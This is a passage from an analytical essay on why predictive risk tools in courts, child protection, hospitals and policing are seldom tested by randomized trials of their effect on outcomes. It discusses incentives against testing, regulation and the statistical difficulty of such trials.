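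The experiment couldn't show whether the recommendations were any good, because hardly anyone acted on them. Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers to follow them during a pilot, which seems worthwhile because it would at least test the advice.

### Kentucky's unemployment office

US states stopped letting caseworkers choose which unemployed people get help with their job search. A 1993 law required states to identify people likely to use up their unemployment benefits. *Evaluation of WPRS Systems* (Dickinson, Decker and Kreutzer, 2002) describes them as people who "therefore, need job search assistance". This assumes that people at high risk are the ones the assistance will help. Most states rank new claimants by predicted risk and fill the available places from the top.

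In Kentucky, random assignment made it possible to measure the effect of requiring claimants to attend a low-cost programme. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective Than the Services Themselves?* reports that claimants who had to attend spent about 2.2 fewer weeks on benefits, received $143 less in benefits and later earned over $1,050 more.

But the ranking may have had little to do with these results, and Kentucky might have done as well by choosing claimants at random. In an earlier version of the paper, Black, Smith and colleagues (2002) found no evidence that people with the longest predicted spells on benefits gained more than others. Many people stopped claiming when they learned that they would have to attend, before they had received any services. A letter about compulsory classes probably has the most effect on people who could find a job soon anyway, and they are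 unlikely to be the ones with the longest predicted spells.

A Michigan pilot referred some welfare recipients to employment services according to a statistical prediction and others at random. Behncke and colleagues report that the targeted referrals improved employment at a reasonable cost. Few studies make this comparison, although it is the one that shows whether a tool is better than no tool at choosing people for a programme.

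### Frequent hospital patients in Camden

About 5 percent of Americans account for half of US health spending, so a programme that kept some of them out of hospital could save a lot of money. The Camden Coalition, a group of health care providers in New Jersey, became famous for trying to do this. It used daily hospital data to find people with repeated admissions, several chronic illnesses and problems such as homelessness or addiction. Nurses, social workers and health workers then visited them at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

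The programme looked very successful. The federal government funded versions of it in other cities, although the published evidence of its effects was a before-and-after study of 36 patients and a comparison of 149 patients with similar people elsewhere. The Coalition then agreed to a randomized trial of 800 patients, which Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) report in *Health Care Hotspotting*.

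| Share of patients admitted to hospital | With the programme | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the six months before they joined the trial | 100% | 100% |
| In the six months after they went home | 62.3% | 61.7% |

The first row is 100 percent because the trial accepted only people with an earlier admission in those six months. The programme's patients had a fall of 38 percentage points. Looking only at them would have missed that the comparison group had the same fall without the programme.

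When a measure varies partly by luck, people chosen when theirs is high will tend to have a lower one the next time, whatever anyone does. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 20 percent chance of being admitted to hospital in any six months. About 200 are admitted, and a programme that has no effect enrols them all. In the next six months, about 40 of them are admitted. Admissions in the group have fallen by 80 percent, though nobody's health has changed.

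The choice of starting point can even reverse the result. The Camden patients' chance of admission rose by 29 percentage points compared with the period from 12 to 18 months before they joined, which could have made the programme look harmful. Schools and child protection agencies can also misjudge a programme this way, because they often flag a pupil after a bad term or a family after a run of reports.

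The Coalition's selection rule found people at high risk. More than 60 percent of the comparison group were back in hospital within six months, so better predictions would not have solved the problem. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that connecting such patients with existing services may not be enough. Staff made an average of 7.6 home visits per patient, but only 28 percent of patients had both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within a week. Some patients had no phone or stable home, and doctors had few free appointments. J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States* lists a later paper on the trial that reports better care coordination, so the programme may have improved the process without changing the outcome.

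The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit. Its 95 percent interval runs from a readmission rate about 6 percentage points lower to one 8 points higher, and other local programmes may have helped the comparison group. The trial also can't show whether the Coalition would have done better with less troubled patients. Patients with two admissions in the previous year gained no more than those with three or more, but both estimates are very imprecise, and patients with fewer than two couldn't join.

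### Referrals from an algorithm and from people in Chicago

READI Chicago, a programme for men at high risk of gun violence, offered an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy. An algorithm picked some of the men from police records, and outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred others. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, randomly assigned 2,456 men to get the offer or not.

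The men chosen by either method were in great danger. The comparison group had 11 shooting or homicide victimizations per 100 men over 20 months. Overall, the offer made no statistically significant difference to the trial's main measure, an index of serious violence. But among the men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent and victimizations by 43 percent.

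Outreach workers may have been able to tell who was ready to take a job and stick with it, which arrest records don't show. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study randomised the offer but not who made the referral, so the two groups of men could differ in other ways. A large percentage fall can also rest on a small number of shootings. The falls were concentrated among outreach referrals with high predicted risk, which suggests using both methods, with an algorithm finding the men in most danger and outreach workers judging which of them the programme could help.

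The Colorado child protection teams may have done something similar. Grimon and Mills think the teams considered how much an investigation would help as well as how high the score was.

### What a tool should predict

An agency that wants to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible should ideally predict how much each person would gain from the help it can offer. This is harder than predicting risk, because the agency can't check a predicted gain against its records the way it can check a predicted dropout.

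The best way to get the evidence is to offer the help at random to people with a wide range of risk scores. In the hospital example, a trial that included both groups of patients would show that the calls did more for the 30 percent group. A trial limited to the patients at highest risk would find a modest benefit, and the hospital would probably keep giving every place to those patients. The wider trial has to be large, though, because detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

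Until an agency has such evidence, it could reasonably use a risk score to rule out people who will almost certainly be fine without help, then draw lots among the rest. The lottery would share out places fairly and produce the data the agency needs to choose better next time. The agency might still put the people in most trouble first because it thinks they have the strongest claim, even if others would gain more. But then it should know roughly how many more readmissions or dropouts that choice would lead to.

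## Who gains and who loses when a tool is tested

Outcome evaluations may be rare partly because the people who could order one usually have more to lose than to gain from the result. A hospital that ran a trial of its risk-prediction tool might discover that its nurses had spent years phoning the wrong patients. That discovery would benefit future patients, but it might not benefit the manager who chose the tool or the company that sold it.

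### Why a well-meaning advocate might avoid a trial

Pritchett's *It pays to be ignorant* (2002) uses a formal model to explain why governments so rarely evaluate their programmes rigorously. In the model, an advocate believes in a programme and wants it to get as much funding as possible. Core supporters will back the programme even if it does little, because they care about the cause or because it pays them. A middle group, roughly the general public, will pay for it if they believe it works well enough. A few economists will support it only if rigorous evidence shows a large effect.

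Funding therefore depends mostly on what the middle group believes. The advocate can try to persuade that group with a credible trial, or with a small pilot and a lot of publicity. If the programme is far more effective than the public requires, as with vaccination, a trial is a good way to win more support. If its effect is probably modest and the public expects a large one, a trial is likely to lead to the programme losing its funding.

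Suppose a county has bought a bail tool, and a board of nine votes each year on whether to keep it. Three supporters always vote yes. Three sceptics will vote yes only if a trial shows the tool prevents at least 30 missed court dates a year. The other three also want it to prevent at least 30, but they don't insist on a trial. A good validation study has led them to assume the figure is about 40, so the board keeps the tool by six votes to three.

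The court's director is less confident:

| Missed dates the tool really prevents each year | Chance, in the director's opinion | Vote without a trial | Vote after an accurate trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 25% | Keep, 6–3 | Keep, 9–0 |
| 20 | 50% | Keep, 6–3 | Drop, 3–6 |
| 0 | 25% | Keep, 6–3 | Drop, 3–6 |

The director thinks the tool is worth its price if it prevents at least 10 missed dates. Without a trial, it prevents 25 on average (0.25 × 60 + 0.5 × 20), a gain of 15 over that minimum. With a trial, the county keeps the tool only if the true figure is 60, so the average gain is 0.25 × (60 − 10) = 12.5. Even a director who cares only about getting people to court, and not about their own career, therefore does better without a trial.

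The board members in the middle, whose standard is 30, would be better off with the trial. For them, keeping the untested tool is worth 25 − 30 = −5, while a trial is worth 0.25 × (60 − 30) = 7.5.

The same director would have wanted a trial if the board had been about to reject the tool, because only good results could then have changed the board's mind. So the model predicts that people will ask for trials of tools they are struggling to get adopted, and lose interest once the tools are adopted.

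Avoiding a test should make a board suspicious of a director only if good tools usually get tested. When hardly any county tests its tool, an untested tool looks normal. Similarly, according to an essay on foreign aid in Boston Review, an institution gains nothing from being the best at learning from its errors if its peers are no better.

### Administrators committed in advance

The psychologist Donald Campbell described the same problem in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). He observed that people advocate reforms "as though they were certain to be successful". An official who has promised success has a strong reason to avoid learning that the reform failed. Campbell called such officials "trapped" and said they prefer evaluations whose results they can control.

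Campbell's main example was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Road deaths reached a record 324 in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered unusually severe enforcement. The next year there were 284 deaths, and Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell pointed out that deaths had always varied a lot from year to year, and that a governor is most likely to order a crackdown after an exceptionally bad year, when deaths would probably fall anyway. The same effect, regression to the mean, made the Camden hospital programme look successful. Campbell concluded that the crackdown did some good, but less than Ribicoff claimed.

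He also gave trapped administrators ironic advice on getting favourable results. They could collect testimonials from grateful clients, or compare people who completed a training course with those who dropped out, since those who finish are probably more determined to begin with. The comparison of quick and slow responses to the TREWS sepsis alert has a similar weakness, although nothing suggests that its researchers were trying to make the tool look good.

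Administrators have a second reason to worry because the data needed to judge a reform can also show how well they do their own jobs. The Philadelphia bail experiment exposed large differences between judges. A judge could oppose testing a tool for that reason alone.

Campbell proposed that politicians commit to solving a problem instead of to a particular solution. They would try policy A for, say, five years and switch to policy B if A didn't work. Such a commitment can change the director's calculation in the invented county. Suppose the board promises that if the tool fails its trial, the county will spend half the money on text reminders, which the director expects to prevent 18 missed dates a year. At half the price, the director requires only 5 prevented dates, so the reminders are worth a net 13. The trial is now worth 12.5 + 0.75 × 13, or about 22, compared with 15 for avoiding it,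 so the director wants the trial even though their opinion of the tool hasn't changed.

### Paying for an answer that others can use

Even an agency that has nothing to fear from a trial may find it a bad investment. Suppose a trial costs $2 million and has a 50 percent chance of showing that a tool is useless. If it did, a county that pays $200,000 a year for the tool would save $1 million over five years by dropping it. The county's expected saving is therefore $500,000, a quarter of what the trial costs. If 300 counties use the same tool, their combined expected saving is $150 million. Many of them might doubt that the result applied to them, but the expected savings would cover the trial's cost if at least four acted on it.

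The *Boston Review* essay lists this as the first of three incentive problems that a working group on aid identified. The second is that agencies reward staff for getting programmes running, so managers spend evaluation money on delivery. The third is Pritchett's problem, that managers avoid finding out whether their programmes work when they think their funding depends on success.

A council that buys a predictive tool to save money is unlikely to pay for a trial of it. When English councils began buying these tools, cuts had reduced their core spending power by 27 percent in real terms since 2010. The University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children’s social care* attributes the adoption of the tools to economic pressure and to reviews of child deaths in which services had missed children at risk. It cites a study that found 53 UK councils using them.

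Fear of blame probably discourages testing too. If a council tests a tool by hiding its score in half of all cases and a child in that half dies, the director will have to explain why the score was hidden. A director is less likely to be questioned for using the tool with every family, even if it is useless.

### What sellers have to prove

Companies that sell medical AI can succeed financially without showing that it helps patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value start-ups mainly on milestones such as FDA clearance, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit. A trial is expensive and slow, and its results could be unfavorable. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials in the census, so companies also decide most of what gets studied. Abulibdeh and colleagues present these barriers as an interpretation and did not test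 how much each one matters.

Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. The older device may have entered the market the same way, so a chain of products can lack evidence from trials. By contrast, new drugs and the highest-risk devices need clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness before approval. The 510(k) route also gives companies less reason to run trials, because after one company pays for a trial, a rival could win clearance by showing that its own product is similar.

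The clearance route can't fully explain the shortage of trials. Only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial, compared with 12 of 126 cardiovascular devices and none of 22 in anaesthesiology, although the same FDA rules apply to all three fields. Perhaps cardiologists are more used to running trials, or perhaps much radiology software makes measurements that don't seem to need one. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't compare these devices with ones without AI, so the shortage may be typical of medical devices in general.

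Some companies that sell to local government are paid by results. For *Freedom of Information Requests on the Use of Data Analytics*, Gillies, Gardner and colleagues obtained a document on a £1.25 million contract between Barking and Dagenham council in London and the software company Xantura, which worked with the consultancy EY. The council had budgeted £550,000 for most of the first two years' costs and planned to fund the rest from savings the two firms identified. A company set up by another London council promised to charge nothing unless it found savings of £50,000. These terms are better for a council than a flat fee if the savings are real. But a seller that identifies its own savings has little reason to want an independent estimate of them, and a saving doesn't show that any family is better off.

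### How one council defined success

Barking and Dagenham council let outside researchers watch it introduce Xantura's OneView system in 2020. OneView combined records from several council services, summarized them for social workers, and sent alerts about residents at risk of events such as homelessness. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024) reports that the council bought the system hoping to improve residents' lives, but its only target was to save £1.2 million by the third year.

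A year later, a report on the system for children's services revised the forecast to £1.132 million over three years. Of this, £777,000 was supposed to come from helping families before their problems got worse. So more than two-thirds of the forecast depended on OneView changing what happened to families, an effect nobody had measured.

Of the six signs of success listed in the same report, two were about staff adopting the system, three were about confidence in it and clarity about decisions, and one was about better services. Instead of measuring outcomes, the council relied on accuracy. When staff ran the model on old records, 88 percent of the cases it would have flagged had gone on to council care, and they took this as grounds for confidence. In one document, the council also noted that 55 percent of flagged cases in another borough had later received a statutory service, and it treated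 this as a sign that the model had correctly found families in need. As in Northampton County, the agency's own decisions helped produce that figure.

One staff member told the researchers, "We know it's working but we don't know how." Others said they needed more evidence, and managers agreed in June 2020 that they still had to decide what success meant. They had bought the system before deciding how to judge it, and by then it was hard to find a comparison. They don't seem to have been hiding a bad result.

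The council's chief executive says the council has since changed its business case and procurement, and warns against specifying a system's uses too tightly in advance. The council hadn't planned for a pandemic when it bought OneView, but staff used the system to find thousands of vulnerable residents weeks before national data arrived. This is a fair argument for flexible software, but it is less convincing for a risk alert about a child, because the council knows from the start what it wants to prevent.

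### Researchers at the door

Outside researchers could supply some of the missing evidence, but they need an agency's records and usually its permission. When Gillies and colleagues asked English councils about data analytics in children's services, only 76 of 149 said they used any, although a national programme for troubled families required participating councils to link data. Some councils said answering would cost too much. Islington and Hackney withheld evaluation reports on their predictive models as commercially confidential.

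This can leave other buyers with a misleading picture, as in Hackney. In June 2019 an EY partner wrote that OneView had supported successful outcomes for residents there. That same year, Hackney ended its work on a system for profiling families. Another council considering a predictive tool could easily find the partner's praise, but not the evaluation reports.

The need for permission also affects which studies get done. An agency is more likely to open its records if it expects a good result, and the tool's developers often already have those records. This may be one reason developers took part in so many of the child protection studies.

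### What the rules require

Governments could overcome these incentives by requiring an outcome evaluation, but current rules mostly require less. The White House budget office (OMB) requires US federal agencies to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI. According to the National Law Review, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test it before use, assess its expected benefit and ongoing impacts, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

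Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* says that the required tests must simulate expected real-world outcomes, which comes fairly close to requiring a test of a tool's effect on outcomes. But a simulation can't show how staff will respond to a score, and an agency can assess expected benefit without a comparison with people for whom nobody used the tool. An agency could probably satisfy these requirements with a validation study and a well-argued document.

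Agencies had 365 days to document compliance and can grant waivers but must disclose them, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The rules cover only federal agencies, not the county courts, city police and local child protection offices that use many of the tools discussed here. The Trump version keeps the basic approach of the Biden version, and Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both to the same decade of advocacy by campaigners, companies and academics.

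The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy standards for high-risk systems and provides for public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using many of them. It doesn't require those bodies to show that people do better with a system than without it. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in 2024 that there was no agreed way to evaluate such tools in public services. The government's 2025 guidance explains how to evaluate them but doesn't require councils to run trials.

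Legislators sometimes make testing harder by requiring everyone to use a tool at once. When Kentucky ordered all its judges to consider a risk score in 2011, it left no comparison group. Politicians can also end a trial early, as happened in Iowa. A law that introduced a tool in randomly chosen counties first would cost little more, but its sponsors would have to admit that they weren't sure the tool worked.

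### Why governments cancel tools

If officials never acted on bad results, they would have little reason to fear a trial. In fact, governments do cancel automated systems. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, banned or cancelled, including fraud detectors and facial recognition as well as risk tools. Each could have several causes:

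| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
| --- | --- |
| The agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, which suggests that agencies care whether a tool works. But "effectiveness" here means doing what the system was designed to do, and a tool can fail at that in ways that are obvious without a trial. Southwark, another London council, described the poor accuracy of Xantura's system in a document it released about ending its use of the system. A tool that predicts well but doesn't change outcomes is much less likely to raise such doubts.

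Agencies also tended to cancel systems late, 31 after putting them into use and only nine after a pilot or test. Seventeen of the 31 had attracted critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. An official who saw this might reasonably conclude that bad news about a tool is dangerous and that saying nothing is fairly safe.

The sample probably exaggerates the role of outsiders, because Redden and colleagues found cases through experts, news reports and public documents. An agency that tested a tool, disliked the result and quietly dropped it might not appear in it. Eighteen of the 61 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, so we can learn little from them about how agencies respond to experience with a tool.

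### Who wanted the trials that happened

The randomized trials described in earlier sections are the exceptions that an explanation based on incentives has to account for.

| Trial | Who ran it | Whose cooperation they needed | Who had a stake in a good result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan bail, 1960s | The Vera Foundation | The courts | Vera, which had designed the scheme |
| Philadelphia bail | Outside researchers, in a study published by the National Institute of Justice | The court and its judges | The court, which had helped design the grid |
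| Dane County bail | A Harvard research lab | The county's courts | The foundation behind the PSA |
| Colorado child protection, from 2020 | Researchers who had not built the tool | The county, and the holders of statewide hospital records | The university centre that supplied the scores |
| Los Angeles policing | Researchers, most of whom held stock in PredPol | The police department | The same researchers |
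| Camden hospital patients | Outside researchers | The Camden Coalition | The Coalition |

In each case, someone wanted an answer enough to organize a trial, and the people in charge agreed to withhold something from part of the caseload. Neither was enough alone. In Philadelphia, the researchers could not have randomized judges without the court's president judge, who would have had difficulty designing the experiment on his own.

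Most of these trials also began while the tool was new to its users. That fits Pritchett's prediction that interest in testing fades after adoption. A simpler explanation is that withholding a new tool is easier than taking away one people already rely on.

Camden is harder to explain, because the Coalition was already famous and had a lot to lose, yet it agreed to a trial. Perhaps its leaders had seen hospital admissions fall so sharply that they expected a trial to win over the sceptics. That would fit Pritchett's model, but explaining refusals by low expectations and agreement by high ones is difficult to disprove unless someone records the expectations beforehand.

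People with a stake in a test did not always get a favourable result. The Los Angeles paper emphasized the analysis that favoured the algorithm, but the trials in Dane County and Camden found no detectable benefit. Researchers who had not created the tool or programme wrote up and published those findings.

Corduneanu-Huci, Dorsch and Maarek (2017), in *Learning to constrain*, used data on 289 randomized trials of development policies in 43 countries from 1995 to 2015 to test whether political incentives affect where trials happen. Governments more likely to lose power were more likely to take part in trials, especially trials of ways to hold officials accountable. The pattern didn't appear in trials whose only partners were charities, universities or donors. They argue that a government expecting defeat wants to limit what its successor can do, and that a trial helps it design rules for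 this.

This suggests that self-interest influences who runs trials, but doesn't always lead politicians to avoid them. The evidence is indirect, since the study used proxies for a government's chance of losing power and didn't examine risk tools.

The same paper describes cases closer to Pritchett's prediction. In the early 1990s most US governors opposed randomized evaluations of welfare programmes because they feared results that fell short of their campaign promises. One evaluator said that governors who boasted of success at least had to face the findings eventually when trials were mandatory. In Colombia, evaluators wanted to delay a cash programme in randomly chosen towns, but the president vetoed the plan because it would have been unpopular in an election year.

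### Do officials simply trust validation?

A less cynical explanation is that officials think a validated tool has already been tested, so a trial never occurs to them. This explanation has a lot of support. APPR tells courts that consistent validation studies are a reason for confidence in the PSA, and Barking and Dagenham cited accuracy figures as though they showed that OneView helped. The Dane County commissioner was sure that the PSA improved his decisions, and someone that sure would have little reason to order a trial, though he did take part in one. Even specialists have confused accuracy with benefit, so the same mistake is understandable in a busy court administrator.

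This explanation works less well for councils that commission evaluations and then withhold them, or for governors who fought random assignment. It also doesn't explain why medical companies, which know what a clinical trial is, run so few that measure patient outcomes. For sellers and elected politicians, self-interest seems the better explanation. For the staff of a court or council, honest belief and a lack of money probably matter more than fear of the result. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because someone who would gain nothing from a trial has little reason to learn what a validation study leaves out.

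A foundation could measure how much the fear of losing a risk tool deters officials from testing it. It would offer 100 counties that already use a tool a free trial of its effect on outcomes. It would also promise half of them, chosen at random, to pay for the tool for three more years whatever the trial found. If officials fear losing the tool, a larger share of the counties with the guarantee should accept, but if they simply see no need for a trial, the share should be about the same in both groups.

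## The technical obstacles to a good trial

Agencies may also lack good trials because such trials are hard to run. The main difficulty is that a score's effect on outcomes can be too small for an ordinary trial to detect. A score leaves most decisions unchanged, and most of the decisions it does change don't affect what the person goes on to do.

### How many cases it takes

The bail trial in Dane County provides realistic numbers. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, showing the PSA to the commissioner reduced signature bonds by 13 percentage points. Griffin and colleagues estimate that about 5 percent of arrested people are responsive cases, and 27 percent of cases without the PSA involved a new crime. Suppose that a court's tool changes 13 decisions in 100, always towards stricter bail, and that 5 in 100 of the people affected are responsive:

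**expected effect = 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0065, or 0.65 percentage points**

New crime would fall from 27 percent to 26.35 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5 percent significance level, the court needs this many cases:

**cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of new crime without and with the tool, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. The trial would need about 73,000 cases in each group. Dane County, which had 2,262 cases in its trial's first year, would need more than 60 years to enroll both groups.

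Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of cases, so the answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Decisions changed | Responsive people among those affected | Expected effect | Cases per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | 10% | 1.3 points | 18,000 |
| 13% | 5% | 0.65 points | 73,000 |
| 5.6% | 5% | 0.28 points | 393,000 |

The middle row assumes that the tool is no more likely to change a decision about a responsive person than about anyone else. If it were twice as likely, the top row would apply. But the 13-point change was for a single high score, and across the first year's cases the PSA changed only about 5.6 percent of decisions. Even the bottom row is optimistic for Dane County, because the PSA made some decisions there more lenient.

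A change in decisions is far easier to detect. A trial with about 230 high-scoring people per group would probably detect a fall in signature bonds from 58 to 45 percent. A county can therefore run a small trial first to find out whether its judges respond to a score, and skip the larger trial if they don't.

### What a null result means

The Dane County trial covered roughly 5,700 arrests. A trial of that size would produce a null result about 91 percent of the time if the tool had an effect of 0.65 points and 95 percent of the time if it had no effect, so a null result provides almost no evidence about which is true.

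The confidence interval is more useful. For new crime, it runs from a decrease of about 1 percentage point with the PSA to an increase of 3 points. At about 2,260 hearings a year, a 1-point decrease would mean about 23 fewer people committing a new crime. According to Greiner and colleagues, the county employs two full-time staff to calculate the scores. If the county wouldn't pay two salaries for a decrease of that size, the result is enough to decide whether the PSA is worth its cost, even though the trial had little chance of detecting the effect we would expect.

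People also misread null results as proof of safety. Griffin and colleagues write that the PSA "caused no harms", but an increase of 3 points would mean almost 70 more people a year committing a new crime. To show that a tool is safe, a court should decide beforehand how large an increase it would accept, then check whether the whole interval is below that limit.

A significant result from a small trial can mislead too. With 5,700 cases, an observed difference must be at least 2.3 points to be significant. If the true effect were 0.65 points, any significant estimate would be at least three and a half times the true size, and about one in 14 significant estimates would be in the wrong direction.

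### Rare crimes in small squares

Police forces face a worse version of this problem, because hardly any crimes happen in the small squares that forecasting software picks. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) examined the statistical power of the Philadelphia experiment, which they had helped to run. Inside the predicted squares, property crime occurred on 3.3 percent of days in the comparison districts and 1.3 percent in districts with marked cars. The rate was 60 percent lower with marked cars, but each group had only five districts over 90 days, so there were 15 days with a crime in the comparison group and 6 in the marked-car group.

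The property crime phase lasted only three months, partly because the police had to prepare for a visit by Pope Francis. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated whether a longer or differently designed trial would have had enough power to detect a 60 percent fall. They used a standard formula and then simulations based on the trial's data.

| Design | Power, formula | Power, simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
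| As the police ran it | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of 5 | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts instead of 10 | 32% | 63% |
| Areas 5 times larger | 36% | over 99% |
| Areas 15 times larger | 85% | over 99% |

Doubling the length hardly helps because days in the same district resemble each other. The same is true of cases before the same judge, and a standard correction shows how much information this costs:

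**effective cases = total cases ÷ [1 + (cases per judge − 1) × correlation]**

The intracluster correlation measures how alike one judge's cases are. Suppose a trial randomizes 20 judges who hear 500 cases each, and the correlation is 0.02. The 10,000 cases then provide only as much information as about 910 independent cases. Doubling the number of cases per judge raises that to only about 950, so adding judges would help much more.

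Larger patrol areas would help because more crimes happen in them. Simulations by Taylor and Ratcliffe suggest that a trial with areas 15 times as large could detect a fall in crime as small as 12 percent. But Taylor and Ratcliffe assumed that crime would rise in proportion to the area, although the software had already picked the worst squares, and that one car would work as well over the larger area. They acknowledge both problems. A police force that enlarges the squares this much is also no longer testing whether software can pinpoint crime to a single block. The original trial's power was probably even lower than the table suggests, because a 60 percent fall based on so few crimes is likely to be an overestimate.

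### When users remember the tool

A court with few judges can get more information by randomizing cases instead of judges, so that each judge decides some cases with the score and some without it. But judges may carry what they learn from one case to the next, as when the Dane County commissioner began to guess hidden scores. Greiner and colleagues add that the commissioner might also remember someone whose score he had seen at an earlier hearing. They accepted this risk partly because randomizing by case number let everyone in the courtroom check that the right cases had a printout.

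Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show that carry-over can make a trial's estimate too low or too high. A judge may follow a tool more often as it becomes familiar, or less often if it flags more people than the judge has time to deal with. Suppose a tool disagrees with a judge in a quarter of cases, always recommending supervision that the judge wouldn't have ordered. The numbers here are invented, but they follow Raji and Liu's models:

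| How the judge reacts | Decisions changed in a trial with scores in half of cases | Decisions changed once every case has a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows a familiar tool more | 10% | 15% |
| Follows a tool less when it flags many people | 10% | 7.5% |

The percentages are shares of scored cases. Both judges produce the same trial result, but the tool's effect in ordinary use is twice as large for one as for the other.

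Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over in Dane County and found no evidence of it. Raji and Liu argue that the test couldn't have detected carry-over if the commissioner's trust in the PSA depended on the share of cases with scores. The test reshuffled the order of the cases but kept that share at about half, so it would have made almost no difference to that trust.

Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate trials in which several judges saw scores at different rates. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. They had to assume how judges would react, so the simulation shows only how large the bias could be. They propose giving some judges the score in every case and others in none, which again requires many judges.

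### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the effects that can arise as a tool's user changes. For example, 80 percent of defendants might come to court when their judges have never had a tool, 84 percent when judges use one for the first time, 82 percent when judges have used it in every case for six months, and 78 percent when judges lose it after six months of use.

| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
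| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Always had the tool, against never had it | 82 − 80 = +2 |
| Immediate | First use, against never had it | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Habituation | Always had the tool, against first use | 82 − 84 = −2 |
| Skilling | Had the tool and lost it, against never had it | 78 − 80 = −2 |

Before adopting the tool permanently, a county needs to know its global effect, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The other effects suggest how to respond. If the tool helps less over time, judges may need refresher training. If it does harm at first and then helps, they should practise before using it on real people. A negative skilling effect means judges have become worse at deciding alone, so a county that dropped the tool would be worse off for a while than if it had never adopted it.

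In this example, a trial that switched the tool on and off between cases might compare roughly 82 percent with 78 percent and show a benefit of 4 points, twice the real benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some users always have the tool, some never have it, some start without it and get it on staggered dates, and some start with it and lose it on staggered dates. On any of these dates, the trial includes new users, experienced users, people who have just lost the tool and people who have never had it. Kentucky had no such mix, so it was hard to tell whether familiarity caused its judges' response to fade.

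The staggered design needs many users because each comparison leaves some of them out. Wang and Baiocchi simulated users who come to rely on a tool more over time, and compared the design's estimates of the global effect with those from randomizing each case. If long use made people 20 percentage points more likely to follow the tool, the staggered design was more accurate only with at least 175 users. For a 10-point increase it needed 833, and for a 5-point increase 3,678. The median trial in their review had 89. A small trial may therefore get a more accurate estimate by randomizing each case, even though that method is biased.

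Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review looked for such changes, although in every trial at least one person used the algorithm more than once. Deciding which trials had looked required some judgement. Wang corrected the AI tool's answer for 36 trials, changing 22 from no to yes.

### Tools that change and outcomes that take years

Software can change during a trial. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* warns that developers may improve a system and that some systems keep learning in use, which makes it hard to link a later outcome to any one version. It recommends quick tests of each change and full evaluations repeated at intervals.

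A hospital could also freeze the software until the trial ends, although patients would then miss any improvements. Or it could let the developer keep updating the tool while a comparison group goes without it. That would show whether having the tool is worthwhile, but not which version helped. Software updates don't explain why there are so few trials of the PSA, because it assigns fixed points to nine facts.

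Waiting for outcomes is a more serious obstacle for courts. Dane County stopped randomizing at the end of 2019, but the researchers followed people for two more years, and the summary of their final results is dated January 2024. Greiner and colleagues describe some of the delays. The county had expected 3,000 to 3,400 hearings a year and got about 2,200, so it extended the trial by six months. Its databases shared no identification number, so staff had to match people by details such as name and date of birth. If someone was arrested elsewhere in Wisconsin but not charged, the record was in the system of one of 71 other district attorneys.

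Gaps like these make a trial less precise, but they don't favour either group if both lose records at the same rate. They would affect a before-and-after study more, because record-keeping often changes over time. The child protection trial in Colorado shows that researchers can get linked records from outside the agency, such as those from hospitals across the state.

### Which obstacles are fatal

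Some of these obstacles are fatal to a particular trial. A county with one commissioner can't learn how judges in general respond to a tool, however many cases it randomizes. A small police force can't measure the effect of patrols on a few squares where crime is rare. Most of the others have a remedy, at a price:

| Obstacle | Remedy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One site has too few cases or users | Pool many sites | Sites must use the same tool and measures, and the average may not fit any one of them |
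| The agency wants everyone to have the tool | Stagger the start in random order | The comparison group shrinks, and it is harder to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time |
| The agency won't randomize | Compare people on either side of a cutoff | The result covers few people: 1,888 pupils in Wisconsin, out of about 215,000 |
| Users carry over what they learn | Randomize users instead of cases | The trial needs many more users |
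| Outcomes are slow or scattered | Link administrative records | Agreements take time, and some matches fail |

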